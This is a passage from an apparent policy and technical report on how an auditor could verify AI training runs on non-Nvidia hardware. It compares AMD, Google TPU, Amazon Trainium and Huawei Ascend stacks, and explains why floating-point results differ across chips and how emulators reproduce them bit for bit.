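The US Department of Justice has been investigating Nvidia's business practices for years. *Nvidia under probe by US justice officials over Hugging Face acquisition* (Hess, 2026) reported in October that the department is also reviewing the company's purchase of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open AI models. According to *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026), the question is whether the $12.9 billion deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI. On 6 December, *США проводят расследование в отношении компании Nvidia* (UNN, 2026) reported that the department was examining Nvidia's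 business and partnerships, not possible crimes, and that Nvidia had said it was ready to cooperate.

France has paid the most attention to CUDA. Its competition authority made an unannounced inspection in the graphics card sector in September 2023 and later expressed concern about the industry's dependence on CUDA, PC Gamer reported. In July 2026, the official in charge said the investigation was almost over (Reuters, *French competition authority's Nvidia probe nearing end*). Investigators had yet to decide whether to issue a statement of objections, a formal accusation that Nvidia could contest. The case could take another year or more after that, according to The Next Web's *France’s antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*. The authority can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, order it to change its behaviour or accept binding promises from it.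 A promise to allow translation of CUDA code would help a verifier more than a fine would.

The European Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software shares out work among GPUs, without conditions in December 2024. China's case concerns the links between chips. Its market regulator approved Nvidia's purchase of the network company Mellanox in 2020 on conditions that included fair supply to Chinese customers. In September 2025, the regulator announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken China's antitrust law. Two months later, the White House said China had agreed to end its investigations into US chip companies, so the case may have more to do with trade negotiations than with opening up Nvidia's technology.

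### A laboratory and an auditor face different costs

A large laboratory can justify an expensive move to another maker's chips. Suppose it spends $10 billion a year on computing and the other chips would cut that by 20%. Even if it needs 200 engineers at $1 million each to move its software, it spends $200 million to save $2 billion a year. It also gains leverage in negotiations with Nvidia. Its main difficulties are speed, reliability across tens of thousands of chips, and getting enough chips.

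An auditor has hardly any of those problems, since it can work slowly and on old chips. Epoch AI found that leading chips typically drop out of frontier training 3.9 years after their release, so a steady supply of used hardware should be available. For an approximate replay, the auditor may not have to port FlashAttention, because it can calculate attention with ordinary PyTorch operations and accept the extra memory traffic.

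But an auditor can't recover its engineering costs through cheaper computing. At $3 an hour, the 90,000 chip-hours needed to re-run 1% of the Apertus training would cost $270,000. Paying five engineers $300,000 a year each to adapt the code for six months would cost $750,000, nearly three times as much. The auditor would have to repeat some of this work for the next developer, who has different custom kernels and perhaps a number format that only Nvidia's chips support. Avoiding dependence on Nvidia would therefore require public funding. The EU's small model-evaluation unit would probably need outside engineers as well.

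Developers' own moves to other hardware could save an auditor much of this expense. A developer that trains on both Nvidia chips and TPUs has already written and tested its main kernels for both, and a regulator could ask for both sets. The auditor would still have to check code from the company under investigation, but it could run that code on chips Nvidia didn't make.

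## Which other accelerators and toolchains could take over the work?

Anthropic runs its Claude models on chips from four makers: Google TPUs, Amazon Trainiums, and Nvidia and AMD GPUs. TMTPost's *黄仁勋现身GTC时，阿莫迪的“扫黄联盟”又出狠招* takes this list from the company's share prospectus. A regulator that wanted to check a Claude training run without Nvidia hardware could therefore ask Anthropic for working code. Few developers can provide such code, so an auditor needs to know what each alternative consists of, how well it handles large models and who can obtain it.

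### AMD Instinct and ROCm

AMD's Instinct chips are the closest to Nvidia's. They are also GPUs, and AMD's software platform, ROCm, has counterparts for most parts of CUDA, including the HIP programming language, hipBLASLt for multiplying matrices and RCCL for moving data between chips.

*Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Meta and AMD, compares AMD's MI350X with Nvidia's B200. The two chips have almost the same peak speed for 16-bit numbers, at 2,300 and 2,250 trillion FLOP/s respectively. The MI350X has more memory (288 gigabytes against 180), but the B200 has faster links to the other chips in its server (900 gigabytes per second against 538).

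The links also work differently. In an eight-chip AMD server, each chip has a separate connection to each of the other seven, and there is no central switch. Anthony, Tokpanov and colleagues (2025), in *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform*, give the bandwidth per chip when *n* of the older MI300X chips exchange data:

bandwidth per chip = (*n* − 1) × 64 gigabytes per second

An AMD chip gets only 64 gigabytes per second when paired with one other chip, but 448 in a full group of eight. Nvidia's switched links give each chip full bandwidth regardless of group size. A training program that divides a model among two or four Nvidia chips may therefore need rearranging to run well on AMD's.

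Anthony and colleagues at IBM, AMD and the AI company Zyphra used the MI300X to train ZAYA1, a mixture-of-experts model with 8.3 billion parameters, of which 760 million are active. The first two phases of training covered 12 trillion tokens and took about 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than 1% of the Apertus run. Zyphra's training program was a modified version of Nvidia's Megatron-LM, so the run still used some Nvidia code. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that nobody had yet validated this set-up on much larger models.

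Meta works on a far larger scale, training recommendation models, which choose posts and adverts for users, on tens of thousands of MI350X chips. Across a representative set of these models, Zhang and colleagues found that the MI350X averaged 101% of the B200's speed. But Meta capped the B200 at 750 watts so that it could cool the chip with air, and allowed the MI350X 1,000 watts. It also redesigned its models to use the AMD chip's larger memory, and an auditor re-running someone else's model can't redesign it. Meta has also trained language models on more than 2,000 MI350X chips, but Zhang and colleagues leave the detailed results for later work.

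The slowdown from skipping the redesign looks tolerable. Meta's combined improvements made training up to 1.5 times as fast as a direct port, so the direct port ran at at least two-thirds of the final speed.

The MI300X performed less well in tests. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites a benchmark in which the chip reached 620 trillion FLOP/s out of an advertised 1,307 trillion and was slower than Nvidia's H100. *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026) also found that it was generally slower than the H100 in training, and that AMD's framework often took up to 15 minutes to start. Both papers attribute the poor performance to immature software.

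Anyone can buy servers with AMD's Instinct GPUs from ordinary server makers, although large customers have reserved much of the coming supply. AMD has agreed to supply Meta with 6 gigawatts of GPUs, in addition to its deal with OpenAI. In July 2026 AMD said Anthropic would take up to 2 gigawatts of its MI450 series, starting in the first half of 2027. According to Wccftech, the MI450 will have 432 gigabytes of memory.

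Anthropic already uses an earlier AMD chip, the MI355X. Under the new agreement, the two companies will also use Claude to speed up ROCm development, and AMD has committed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic.

### Google TPU

A TPU does most of its arithmetic in systolic arrays, grids of multiply-and-add units through which numbers pass in step. The compiler plans most of the data movement in advance. In Google's Ironwood generation, each chip connects directly to six neighbours in a three-dimensional grid whose edges wrap around. A single Ironwood system can contain 9,216 chips.

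The compiler is called XLA. Google's researchers mostly write for it in JAX, a Python library for numerical computing. PyTorch users long relied on an adapter that was a poor fit for how PyTorch works. *TorchTPU* (Basile, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes its replacement. Chang and Hsiao, citing Reuters, reported that Meta, where PyTorch began, has been helping with the replacement.

TorchTPU can run a program one operation at a time or compile it as a whole. According to daily.dev's summary of Google's post, it can also merge neighbouring operations as the program runs, which increases speed by 50–100% or more. The slower "strict" mode would probably suit an auditor better, because it follows PyTorch's normal behaviour and leaves fewer hidden changes to explain.

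Of the alternatives, Google's TPUs have the longest record with large models. Google trains Gemini on them, and Apple used 8,192 of them for the server model it described in 2024. Google's paper on PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, reports model FLOP utilisation of 46.2% and hardware FLOP utilisation of 57.8% for a run on 6,144 chips. Those figures are old, but they are well within the usual range for Nvidia clusters.

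Open models from other companies also run on TPUs. LMSYS's *RadixArk Joins Forces with Google to Bring Full SGLang Features to TPUs* (2026) lists Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi among the model families that the open-source serving program SGLang supports there.

Until 2026, anyone who wanted a TPU had to rent it from Google. In July, Ghoshal (2026) reported in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* that the chips were becoming a commercial hardware business, though Google still kept most of them for itself. TPUs now run in Meta's data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers*. Google is also supplying Crux AI, a new cloud company led by a former Google executive, according to ServerNews' *Crux AI будет строить ИИ ЦОД и продавать Google TPU всем желающим* (2026).

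On 27 October, Google and Oracle announced that Oracle's cloud would offer TPUs from 2027. Hale called it the first time that TPUs would be available from a rival cloud (*The next generation of AI will require a diverse range of compute*, 2026). The companies have not disclosed the capacity, prices or TPU models, according to EconoTimes (*Google Plans to Bring Its TPU Chips to Oracle Cloud in 2027*, 2026). OpenAI said in the same week that it planned to buy TPUs (Parekh, *AI*, 2026). On 1 December, Google's head of AI infrastructure, Amin Vahdat, said the company would look for more distributors.

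These are deals between very large companies, and an auditor who wants a few dozen TPUs still has no obvious way to buy them. The Oracle deal should at least let auditors rent some from a company other than Google.

### Amazon Trainium

Amazon's Trainium chips also use systolic arrays and depend heavily on their compiler. Their software is called Neuron. Until recently, PyTorch programs ran on Trainium through the same kind of XLA adapter as on TPUs, but AWS, Amazon's cloud division, announced that it would drop the adapter after PyTorch 2.9. Its replacement, TorchNeuron, entered public beta on 19 October 2026, according to AWS (2026).

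Developers who need more speed can write their own kernels in NKI, Amazon's kernel language for Trainium, which lets them control the order of operations and memory use. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) calls this control "hard mode" and automatic conversion from PyTorch "easy mode". The converted code may be inefficient, but it should run, which is roughly enough for an auditor.

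Reactor, an AI infrastructure startup, began moving a model to Trainium in March 2026. Its engineers had the model running within a couple of months, with help from a few Amazon employees and many AI agents. Reactor still does most of its work on Nvidia chips.

Anthropic's use of Trainium is the best evidence that the chips can handle very large models. By April 2026, the company was using more than a million Trainium2 chips to train and run Claude, according to TMTPost. Amazon also lists several open models that run on the newer Trainium3, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and the Chinese models Kimi-K3 and GLM-5.2.

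Few utilisation figures for large Trainium runs are public, and for now an auditor could time the chips only inside Amazon's cloud. Amazon plans to ship Trainium systems to customers' own data centres from late 2027, and its engineers are already testing them in buildings that AWS didn't design. By the time they ship, customers may prefer Trainium4, which Amazon expects to be ten times as fast as its predecessor with 4-bit numbers. According to TechSpot, the research firm SemiAnalysis puts the price of a Trainium3 at $20,000 to $25,000 and that of a comparable Nvidia GB200 at about $53,000.

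### Huawei Ascend

Huawei's Ascend chips are the main alternative in China. The 910C peaks at about 780 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, roughly a third of the B200's speed. Huawei compensates by using more chips, and its CloudMatrix system connects 384 of them with optical links. Huawei's software platform, CANN, plays the same role as CUDA. Developers can use it through Huawei's own framework, MindSpore, or through a PyTorch plug-in.

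By its own account, Huawei has trained models on its Ascend chips at the scale that regulators care about. Its engineers reported in 2025 that they had trained Pangu Ultra, a dense model with 135 billion parameters, on 13.2 trillion tokens using 8,192 chips. By the usual formula, the training run took about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, just above the EU's threshold. They also reported 30% model FLOP utilisation when training a mixture-of-experts model with 718 billion parameters on about 6,000 chips.

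Outside developers have had more trouble. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, met persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training, while still using Ascend for inference. DeepSeek's planned Huawei data centre is also for running models, which suggests that Ascend has established itself in inference rather than training.

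An auditor outside China would have legal as well as technical problems with these chips. In May 2025, the US Commerce Department warned that using them could breach US export controls, because Huawei had probably had them made with US technology and without the necessary licence.

### Cerebras, Intel and other Chinese makers

Cerebras makes a chip the size of a dinner plate from a whole silicon wafer, with the memory next to the arithmetic units. It generates text very quickly, and OpenAI has contracted for 750 megawatts of Cerebras capacity for that purpose. Developers have also trained models on it, but its design and compiler are so unusual that an auditor using it would learn little about how a GPU program behaved.

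Intel's Gaudi 3 has 128 gigabytes of memory and a listed peak of about 1.8 quadrillion FLOP/s. It is easy to buy, but few developers have trained very large models on it, and Intel is moving its future AI products to a GPU design. In China, Baidu and Alibaba design chips mainly for their own services, while Cambricon and Moore Threads sell to others. Moore Threads closely imitates CUDA's programming model, which could make CUDA code easier to translate. Few engineers outside China have experience with any of these Chinese chips.

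| | AMD Instinct | Google TPU | Amazon Trainium | Huawei Ascend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip and links | GPU; direct links among eight chips, racks from the MI450 on | Systolic arrays; grid of up to 9,216 chips | Systolic arrays; Amazon's own links | Systolic-style matrix units; optical links among 384 chips |
| Compiler and libraries | ROCm, HIP, hipBLASLt, RCCL | XLA, JAX, TorchTPU | Neuron, NKI, TorchNeuron | CANN, MindSpore, PyTorch plug-in |
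| Large models | ZAYA1 and Meta's recommendation models (trained); Claude (runs) | Gemini, Claude, Apple's server model | Claude | Pangu Ultra (trained); DeepSeek (served) |
| Measured efficiency | 101% of B200 speed on Meta's models; 47% of peak in an MI300X test | 46% model FLOP utilisation (PaLM, 2022) | Few public figures | 30% model FLOP utilisation (Huawei, 2025) |
| Who can get it | Anyone, from server makers or clouds | Cloud customers; a few large buyers | AWS customers; outside buyers from late 2027 | Mainly buyers in China |

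### Where portable code stops being portable

Several software layers promise to make the choice of chip unimportant. Each of them works for part of a training program.

For most models, PyTorch offers the most portability for the least effort. For each operation, it looks up which device holds the data and calls that device's kernel. Chip makers can register their own devices through a slot that PyTorch reserves for them. Conference slides from AWS (2026) show that TorchNeuron uses this slot, so a program can select a device called "neuron" instead of "cuda". TorchTPU works the same way. This approach fails when the chip maker hasn't supplied a kernel for an operation, or when the program calls a custom CUDA kernel directly.

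Triton, a language that OpenAI released for writing custom kernels, fills part of that gap. The programmer describes what should happen to a block of numbers, and the compiler decides which threads do it. The same source code can run on Nvidia and AMD GPUs, but the programmer usually chooses block sizes and other settings to suit one chip. Zhang and colleagues made hand-written and compiler-generated kernels run 1.6 to 2 times faster on AMD by tuning such details. The untuned kernels still ran at half their tuned speed or better, so an auditor could often skip the tuning. Triton is harder to use on TPUs and Trainiums, because Google and Amazon have their own kernel languages, Pallas and NKI.

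OpenXLA, an open-source project that grew out of Google's compiler, translates a whole JAX or PyTorch program into StableHLO, a fixed set of operations such as "add" and "multiply these matrices", and then compiles the result for a particular chip. vLLM, an open-source program for serving models, uses a single translation path to run both JAX and PyTorch models on TPUs. The StableHLO version of a program would also make a good record for an auditor, who could read what the program was supposed to calculate without knowing anything about the chip. Custom kernels are again the weak point, because StableHLO can represent one as a single "custom call", which gives its name, inputs and outputs but doesn't describe the calculation in standard operations.

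SYCL is an open standard for writing parallel programs in C++, and Intel has done the most to promote it. It has compilers for Intel, Nvidia and AMD GPUs, and Intel offers a tool that translates CUDA source code into SYCL. No single company controls the standard, which makes it appealing for a public auditor. But AI developers mostly write kernels in CUDA or Triton, so the auditor would have to translate them first, and SYCL doesn't help with TPUs or Trainiums.

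AMD's HIPIFY tools translate CUDA source code into HIP. One version uses a compiler to analyse the program, while another replaces CUDA names with their HIP equivalents. For example, cudaMalloc, the function that reserves memory, becomes hipMalloc. Most CUDA programs then run on AMD chips with little manual work.

Translated code may run inefficiently on AMD chips, because a kernel written for Nvidia's groups of threads may use AMD's larger ones poorly. Some Nvidia libraries also have no AMD equivalent. At Meta, AI agents compile the translated code, read the error messages and make changes until it builds. If a library is missing, they can write a substitute that imitates it. Each substitute could contain a mistake, so an auditor would need to test it against the original before relying on it to accuse a developer.

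### Which stack would suit an auditor?

For an auditor, a slow chip is a much smaller problem than a chip whose software only the vendor can inspect. All of these stacks mix open and closed parts.

| Stack | Open source | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, for comparison | Part of the driver, NCCL | cuBLAS, cuDNN, the last stage of the compiler, firmware |
| AMD ROCm | Most of the driver, the compiler, and the matrix and communication libraries | Firmware |
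| Google TPU | JAX, StableHLO, TorchTPU and the general parts of XLA | The TPU-specific part of the compiler, the runtime software, firmware |
| Amazon Neuron | TorchNeuron, the driver, some kernels | Firmware; in late 2025, also the main compiler and the runtime software |
| Huawei CANN | The PyTorch plug-in, MindSpore, many of the libraries | Parts of the compiler, firmware |

Amazon and Huawei have been opening more of their software, so their rows may soon be out of date. AWS (2025) announced an open-source compiler for NKI, but at first offered it only as a private beta. Huawei promised in September 2025 to publish most of CANN by the end of that year, but only the interfaces of its compiler.

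ROCm is the most open of the four alternatives, and its matrix library shows why that matters. The library contains many kernels for the same operation and has to choose one for each size of matrix. Meta and AMD's new method, Origami, estimates how long each candidate block size would take:

time per block = first load + number of steps × (the slower of arithmetic and memory traffic) + final store

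The library picks the quickest kernel, and its choices are 93% as good as those from exhaustive testing. An auditor can read the selection rule in the source code, predict which kernel the library will use and fix the choice in advance. Nvidia's cuBLAS makes similar choices, but its source code is secret. AMD also publishes manuals for its chips' instructions, so the auditor can check what the compiler produced.

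An auditor needs only a modest amount of hardware. Re-running 1% of the Apertus training takes about 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which sixteen MI350X servers with eight chips each would finish in about twelve days, even at 20% utilisation. Memory shouldn't be a problem either. A common training recipe stores about 16 bytes per parameter, or 1.1 terabytes for a model with 70 billion parameters, and each server has 2.3 terabytes.

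Owning the servers also helps with confidentiality. A developer may refuse to send its weights and data to a cloud company that competes with it, and a cloud company can see what each customer rents. An auditor with its own machines can keep them offline in a locked room. AMD is currently the only one of the four alternatives whose hardware a European or American auditor could readily buy in small quantities.

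AMD is less securely independent of the developers than of Nvidia. If its planned investment in Anthropic goes ahead, every supplier of chips for Claude will own part of the company, since Google and Amazon are already investors and Nvidia announced an investment of up to $10 billion in 2025. These stakes matter a great deal if the auditor relies on a supplier's signed records or billing data, but less if the auditor replays the work on purchased chips. To interfere with a replay, a supplier would have to plant a fault in advance that would detect the audited run and change its result.

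Anthropic's engineers have written low-level kernels for Trainium and contributed code to Neuron, and Claude is now helping to develop ROCm. An auditor checking Anthropic could therefore be using tools that Anthropic helped to write. If the tools are open source, the auditor can see which changes came from Anthropic and, if necessary, use an older version or replace those parts.

The right choice also depends on whose run the auditor is checking. If Google trained a model on TPUs with JAX, an auditor could run most of the same program on Nvidia or AMD GPUs, since XLA compiles for those too, but would have to replace Google's custom TPU kernels. Nvidia would then be a reasonable source of independent hardware, even though auditors would want to avoid it when checking most other developers.

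## Does the same computation give the same result on a different chip?

An auditor who replays part of an Nvidia training run on AMD chips will usually get slightly different numbers, even if the developer was honest. The differences begin in the last digit, but they can grow because each training step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (Yang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which differences this small between two training runs led to meaningfully different models. An auditor who wants an exact match has to find and reproduce every source of these differences.

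### Why the order of additions matters

AI chips store numbers in floating-point formats, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The 16-bit format FP16 keeps 11 binary digits, or bits. Its values lie close together near zero but are 32 apart between 32,768 and 65,504, the largest number it can hold. The chip has to round any result that falls between two of these values.

Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, show the consequence with three numbers: 65504, −65504 and 1. Adding the two large numbers first gives the right answer:

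(65504 + −65504) + 1 = 0 + 1 = 1

Starting with −65504 and 1 gives a different one:

65504 + (−65504 + 1) = 65504 + −65504 = 0

FP16 has no −65503, so the chip rounds the result to −65504 and the 1 disappears. Both calculations follow the rules of the format. In a language model, each number produced by a matrix multiplication is typically the sum of thousands of products. Chips compute many parts of such a sum at once and then combine them, so how they divide the work affects the result.

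### Differences built into the chip

Accelerators multiply matrices in special circuits, which Nvidia calls tensor cores and AMD calls matrix cores. These circuits add several products in one step. An A100, for example, adds eight products to a running total. It lines up all nine numbers with the largest one, as a person lines up decimal points, and cuts off any digits that extend too far to the right.

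Badash and colleagues' other example multiplies two short lists of numbers in pairs and adds up the results:

A = [65504, 1, −65504, 1]

B = [1, 0.001, 1, 0.001]

The products 65504, 0.001, −65504 and 0.001 sum to exactly 0.002. Badash and colleagues report that an Nvidia L40S returns 0 and an A100 returns 0.0020.

The A100 result is probably a mistake, although the effect is real. Khattak and Mikaitis (2025), in *Accurate Models of NVIDIA Tensor Cores*, found that the matrix circuits of the two chips treat FP16 numbers identically, and Badash and colleagues' own description of the two chip generations agrees. The arithmetic also points to a different chip. If the largest product lies between 2^*e* and 2^(*e*+1), a circuit that keeps *f* binary places cuts every product down to a multiple of:

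2^(*e* − *f*)

Here *e* is 15. The A100 and the L40S keep 24 places, so the smallest amount they can register is 2^−9, or about 0.00195. Each 0.001 is smaller than that and is dropped, so both chips should return 0. The H100 keeps 25 places and can register 2^−10, or about 0.00098. It cuts each 0.001 to 0.00098 and returns 0.00195, which rounds to 0.0020.

The table shows how each chip's circuits handle FP16 numbers, and the last column applies those rules to the example. The AMD details come from *Accurate Models of AMD Matrix Cores* (Khattak, Mikaitis and Graziani, 2026).

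| Chips | Products added per step | Binary places kept | Final rounding | Result of the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100 | 4 | 23 | Cuts off extra digits | 0 |
| Nvidia A100, L40S | 8 | 24 | Cuts off extra digits | 0 |
| Nvidia H100, H200, B200 | 16 | 25 | Cuts off extra digits | 0.00195 |
| AMD MI100 | 4 | All of them | To the nearest value | 0.00200 |
| AMD MI210, MI250 | 4, in pairs | 23, rounding after every addition | To the nearest value | 0 |
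| AMD MI300X | 8 | 24 | To the nearest value | 0 |

The A100 and AMD's MI300X give the same result here, but they disagree on other inputs because the MI300X adds the products together before adding the running total. Suppose the running total is 1 and the new products are 2^−24, 2^−25 and 2^−25. The MI300X sums the three products to 2^−23 and returns 1 + 2^−23. The A100 first aligns the products with the 1, which drops both 2^−25 terms. It then cuts off the 2^−24 at the end and returns 1.

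Chip makers have good reasons to choose different designs. PyTorch's *Some matrix multiplication engines are not as accurate as we thought* explains that the adders in matrix multiplication circuits need many more bits than the multipliers, so the precision of the sum greatly affects the chip's area and power use. Makers rarely publish their choices. For example, Nvidia's documentation does not specify the order of additions or the rounding (Valpey, 2025).

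The differences are larger for 8-bit numbers. The H100's dedicated 8-bit instruction keeps only 13 binary places, while the newer B200 keeps 25. The H100 has another instruction that converts 8-bit numbers to FP16 before multiplying them, so the same chip can give two answers for the same inputs, depending on which instruction the program uses.

Separate circuits calculate exponentials, reciprocals and square roots. Cankaya (2026) found in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* that these circuits' results can differ from the correctly rounded answer by up to two units in the last place.

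Different chips of the same model give the same results. Cankaya rented A100s from two cloud companies and got identical results from both. Two versions of the H100 and the newer H200 also gave results that matched in every bit. An auditor who can use Nvidia hardware therefore doesn't need the developer's own machines.

### Differences that come from software

A matrix circuit handles only a few products at a time, so software has to divide a long sum into steps and combine the results. Suppose each number in the output is a sum of 576 products. The program can add all 576 in one sequence, or it can give 192 to each of three groups of threads and then add the three subtotals. The two methods round at different points, so their results can differ. Yang and colleagues found that Nvidia's matrix library, cuBLAS, used three groups of 192 for one such multiplication on a GB300.

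cuBLAS chooses a method partly by the shape of the matrices, which depends on the batch size, the number of requests that the model processes together. A user can therefore get a slightly different answer when more people are using the service. In Cankaya's tests, the content of the other requests never mattered, only their number. Batch size also stopped mattering while the model was reading prompts longer than about 4,000 tokens, because the library settled on the same method for all of them.

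The library version can also affect the result. Moving from version 11.8 of Nvidia's CUDA software to 12.1 changed a model's internal values by 1–5% on an A100, while moving from 12.8 to 12.9 changed nothing. Dividing each layer of a model among several chips can change the order of additions, but putting whole layers on different chips doesn't, because each chip passes its finished results to the next.

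These software choices help explain why two chips with the same matrix arithmetic can still give different results. Cankaya ran a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in FP16 on several chips and measured the distance between their internal values. The distance was 0.450 between the A100 and the L40S, almost as large as the 0.526 between the A100 and the H100. Since the A100 and the L40S multiply FP16 matrices identically, most of the difference between them probably comes from the kernels the library chooses for each chip.

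Users can notice the effects. Yang and colleagues cite measurements on another 7-billion-parameter model where changing the batch size, the number of GPUs and the GPU generation changed accuracy by up to nine percentage points and the length of some answers by thousands of tokens.

An auditor doesn't have to copy every setting, though. In a matrix multiplication, changing which threads calculate which part of the output, or how early the program loads data, doesn't change any sum. For attention kernels, the auditor has to match the block size too, because it affects the result.

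### When the result really is random

With all the differences so far, the same chip, software and inputs still give the same bits every time. Atomic additions are the exception, because several threads add their subtotals to one number in memory and the chip processes them in whatever order they arrive. That order depends on details such as memory delays and temperature, so it can change from one run to the next.

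Cankaya found this kind of randomness in only a few kernels for models with compressed, integer weights. One version of Qwen 3 8B gave identical probabilities on every run with the Marlin kernel. With Marlin switched off, the serving program used the ExLlama kernel, whose source code contains atomic additions, and the probabilities changed between runs.

Training is more exposed to this problem. FlashAttention-3, for example, uses atomic additions in some versions of its backward pass, although it has a setting that fixes their order. DeepSeek avoided the problem in its V4 model by giving each group of processing units its own buffer and adding the buffers in a fixed order. If a developer uses atomic additions and keeps no record of their order, an auditor can't count on an exact match even on the developer's own machines.

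### Predicting a single matrix step

If a chip's result is repeatable, someone who knows all the rules the chip follows can calculate the same result on another machine. Chip makers don't publish these rules, so researchers have worked them out by experiment.

Badash and colleagues tested which products a chip adds together by giving one group of products large values that cancel out and giving the others tiny values. If the result matched a run in which the large values were all zero, the large values had cancelled before the chip added the tiny ones. They tried every possible group of the 16 products in a multiplication. On the A100's generation of chips, only the group containing the running total and the first eight products gave a match, so the chip must add those together before adding the other eight. They used similar tests to find how many digits the chip kept and how it rounded.

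Badash and colleagues then wrote a program, Hawkeye, that follows the same rules on an ordinary processor. It covers three generations of Nvidia chips and some 16-bit and 8-bit number formats. Its results matched the chips' bit for bit on 100,000 random multiplications of 16 × 16 matrices, and it also reproduced multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices. The researchers left whole models and attention for later work.

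Targeted tests can find only the features that researchers think to look for. Khattak and Mikaitis, at the University of Leeds, therefore also compared their software models with real chips on millions of random inputs, investigated every mismatch and revised the models. This revealed that Nvidia's circuits add products before putting them into standard form, which can preserve a digit. After a user reported a bug, they also found a special rule for extremely small numbers. Their final models matched 11 Nvidia GPUs.

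The two researchers and a colleague at Argonne National Laboratory used the same approach on three generations of AMD chips. They revised their model of the MI300 series four times, the last time after a single mismatch in 1.25 million tests. Khattak and colleagues then ran 10 million tests for each 16-bit and 19-bit format, and 20 million for the 8-bit formats, and found no mismatches.

Ten million tests without a mismatch imply, with very high confidence, that fewer than about 1.4 in a million similar inputs would produce one. But multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices involves 4.3 billion calculations of the size tested, so that limit would allow about 6,000 mismatches. The true number is probably much lower, partly because the tests included many extreme values that are rare in a working model. An auditor should still test the software on numbers from the model under investigation before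 accusing anyone.

*MMA-Sim* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar simulator from Microsoft Research that covers eight Nvidia and two AMD chip generations. It reports exact matches on more than a million random tests for each instruction. Khattak and colleagues disagreed with one detail in the paper's description of the MI300 series, but found that the published code was correct. An auditor should therefore rely on tested code instead of a paper's description.

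### Reconstructing Nvidia's closed library

To reproduce a large matrix multiplication, an auditor needs both an accurate model of a single matrix step and the order in which the library ran the steps. Yang and colleagues worked out that order for cuBLAS from the outside in September 2026.

The main test uses a large number, its negative and a tiny number, with zeros everywhere else. The tiny number stays at the start of the sum while the large pair moves to later positions. If all three are in the same part of the sum, the chip adds the large number to the tiny one and the tiny one disappears. If the large pair falls entirely in a later part, it cancels there and the tiny number survives. In the sum of 576 products, the tiny number first survived when the pair reached position 192, so the first boundary is there. It disappeared again when the next boundary, at 384, separated the large number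 from its negative.

Yang and colleagues compiled tables of these choices for the H100, GB200 and GB300, then wrote replacement kernels in Triton. On the GB300, they tested 110,813 random FP16 matrix shapes with ten sets of inputs each. The replacements matched cuBLAS exactly on all but 60 shapes, and those mismatches exposed a bug in cuBLAS.

For one matrix shape that triggers the bug, each result should be the sum of 8,648 products. cuBLAS divides the work among nine groups of threads, gives each group 960 products, and never adds the last eight. Multiplying two matrices of ones therefore gives 8,640 instead of 8,648. Ordinary PyTorch multiplication doesn't trigger the bug, but a program that calls cuBLAS directly can. An honest developer's results could then contain the error, and an auditor using a correct library would get a mismatch.

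The replacement kernels are fast enough for practical use, running large multiplications at 56–93% of the speed of cuBLAS. But they still use Nvidia's matrix circuits, so the auditor still depends on Nvidia's hardware. Yang and colleagues' description treats the sum inside each matrix instruction as exact, whereas Khattak and Mikaitis showed that the chips cut off digits there. This makes no difference when an Nvidia chip does the adding, but to reproduce the chip's results on an ordinary processor, a program would have to combine Yang and colleagues' order of steps with Khattak and Mikaitis's more detailed model of each step.

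### Running a whole model without a GPU

Cankaya's emulator, published in June 2026, goes furthest towards reproducing a complete model. It runs entirely on ordinary processors and uses the Leeds and Microsoft descriptions of the matrix circuits. For the exponential circuit, Cankaya ran every possible 32-bit input through the chip and stored the results in a 4-gigabyte table. In FlashAttention-2, Nvidia's compiler merges a multiplication and an addition so that the chip rounds once instead of twice, and the emulator does the same. To reproduce cuBLAS's behaviour, Cankaya catalogued which kernel cuBLAS uses for each matrix shape.

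The emulator correctly predicted every bit of a full pass through Qwen 3 4B, a 4-billion-parameter model with 36 layers. Cankaya showed this only for an A100 and for texts of 32 and 250 tokens. In a separate test of one attention block on a 4,000-token text, all 71 million intermediate values matched. The feed-forward part of a layer, which processes each token after attention, also matched on the L40, L40S and H100.

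The emulator failed in only one case, on an H100 with a 100-token text, where it got 37.9% of the values from one multiplication wrong. cuBLAS had used a secret kernel from the nvjet family, which the emulator didn't cover. Yang and colleagues later reconstructed cuBLAS on the H100, so their tables may fill this gap.

An auditor using such an emulator needs to know the chip model, the exact weights, how the developer divided the model among chips, the software versions and the batch size at each step. Only the batch size normally changes while a model is in use, so the developer has little extra to record. A false entry could show up in the results if it affects the rounding.

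### Can software make different chips agree?

Khattak and colleagues write that reproducing small matrix results on different devices "cannot be achieved by software control". They mean two chips that each use their own matrix circuits, so the claim doesn't contradict the emulators. No setting can make an MI300X add the running total at the same point as an H100, because that order is built into the circuit.

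An emulator carries out each alignment, cut and rounding with ordinary integer arithmetic instead of the matrix circuits, so it gives the same answer on any working processor. Khattak and colleagues' own software models work this way, so they clearly don't mean that one machine can't be used to predict another's results. An AMD chip could emulate an H100 on its general-purpose circuits, though it would lose most of its speed.

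The problem is also specific to the low-precision formats used for AI. Nvidia's 64-bit matrix circuits follow the international standard for floating-point arithmetic, so chips from different generations can give the same result if the software fixes the order of additions. Training large models in 64-bit numbers would be far too slow, but some replay protocols call for developers to use arithmetic that several kinds of chip can reproduce.

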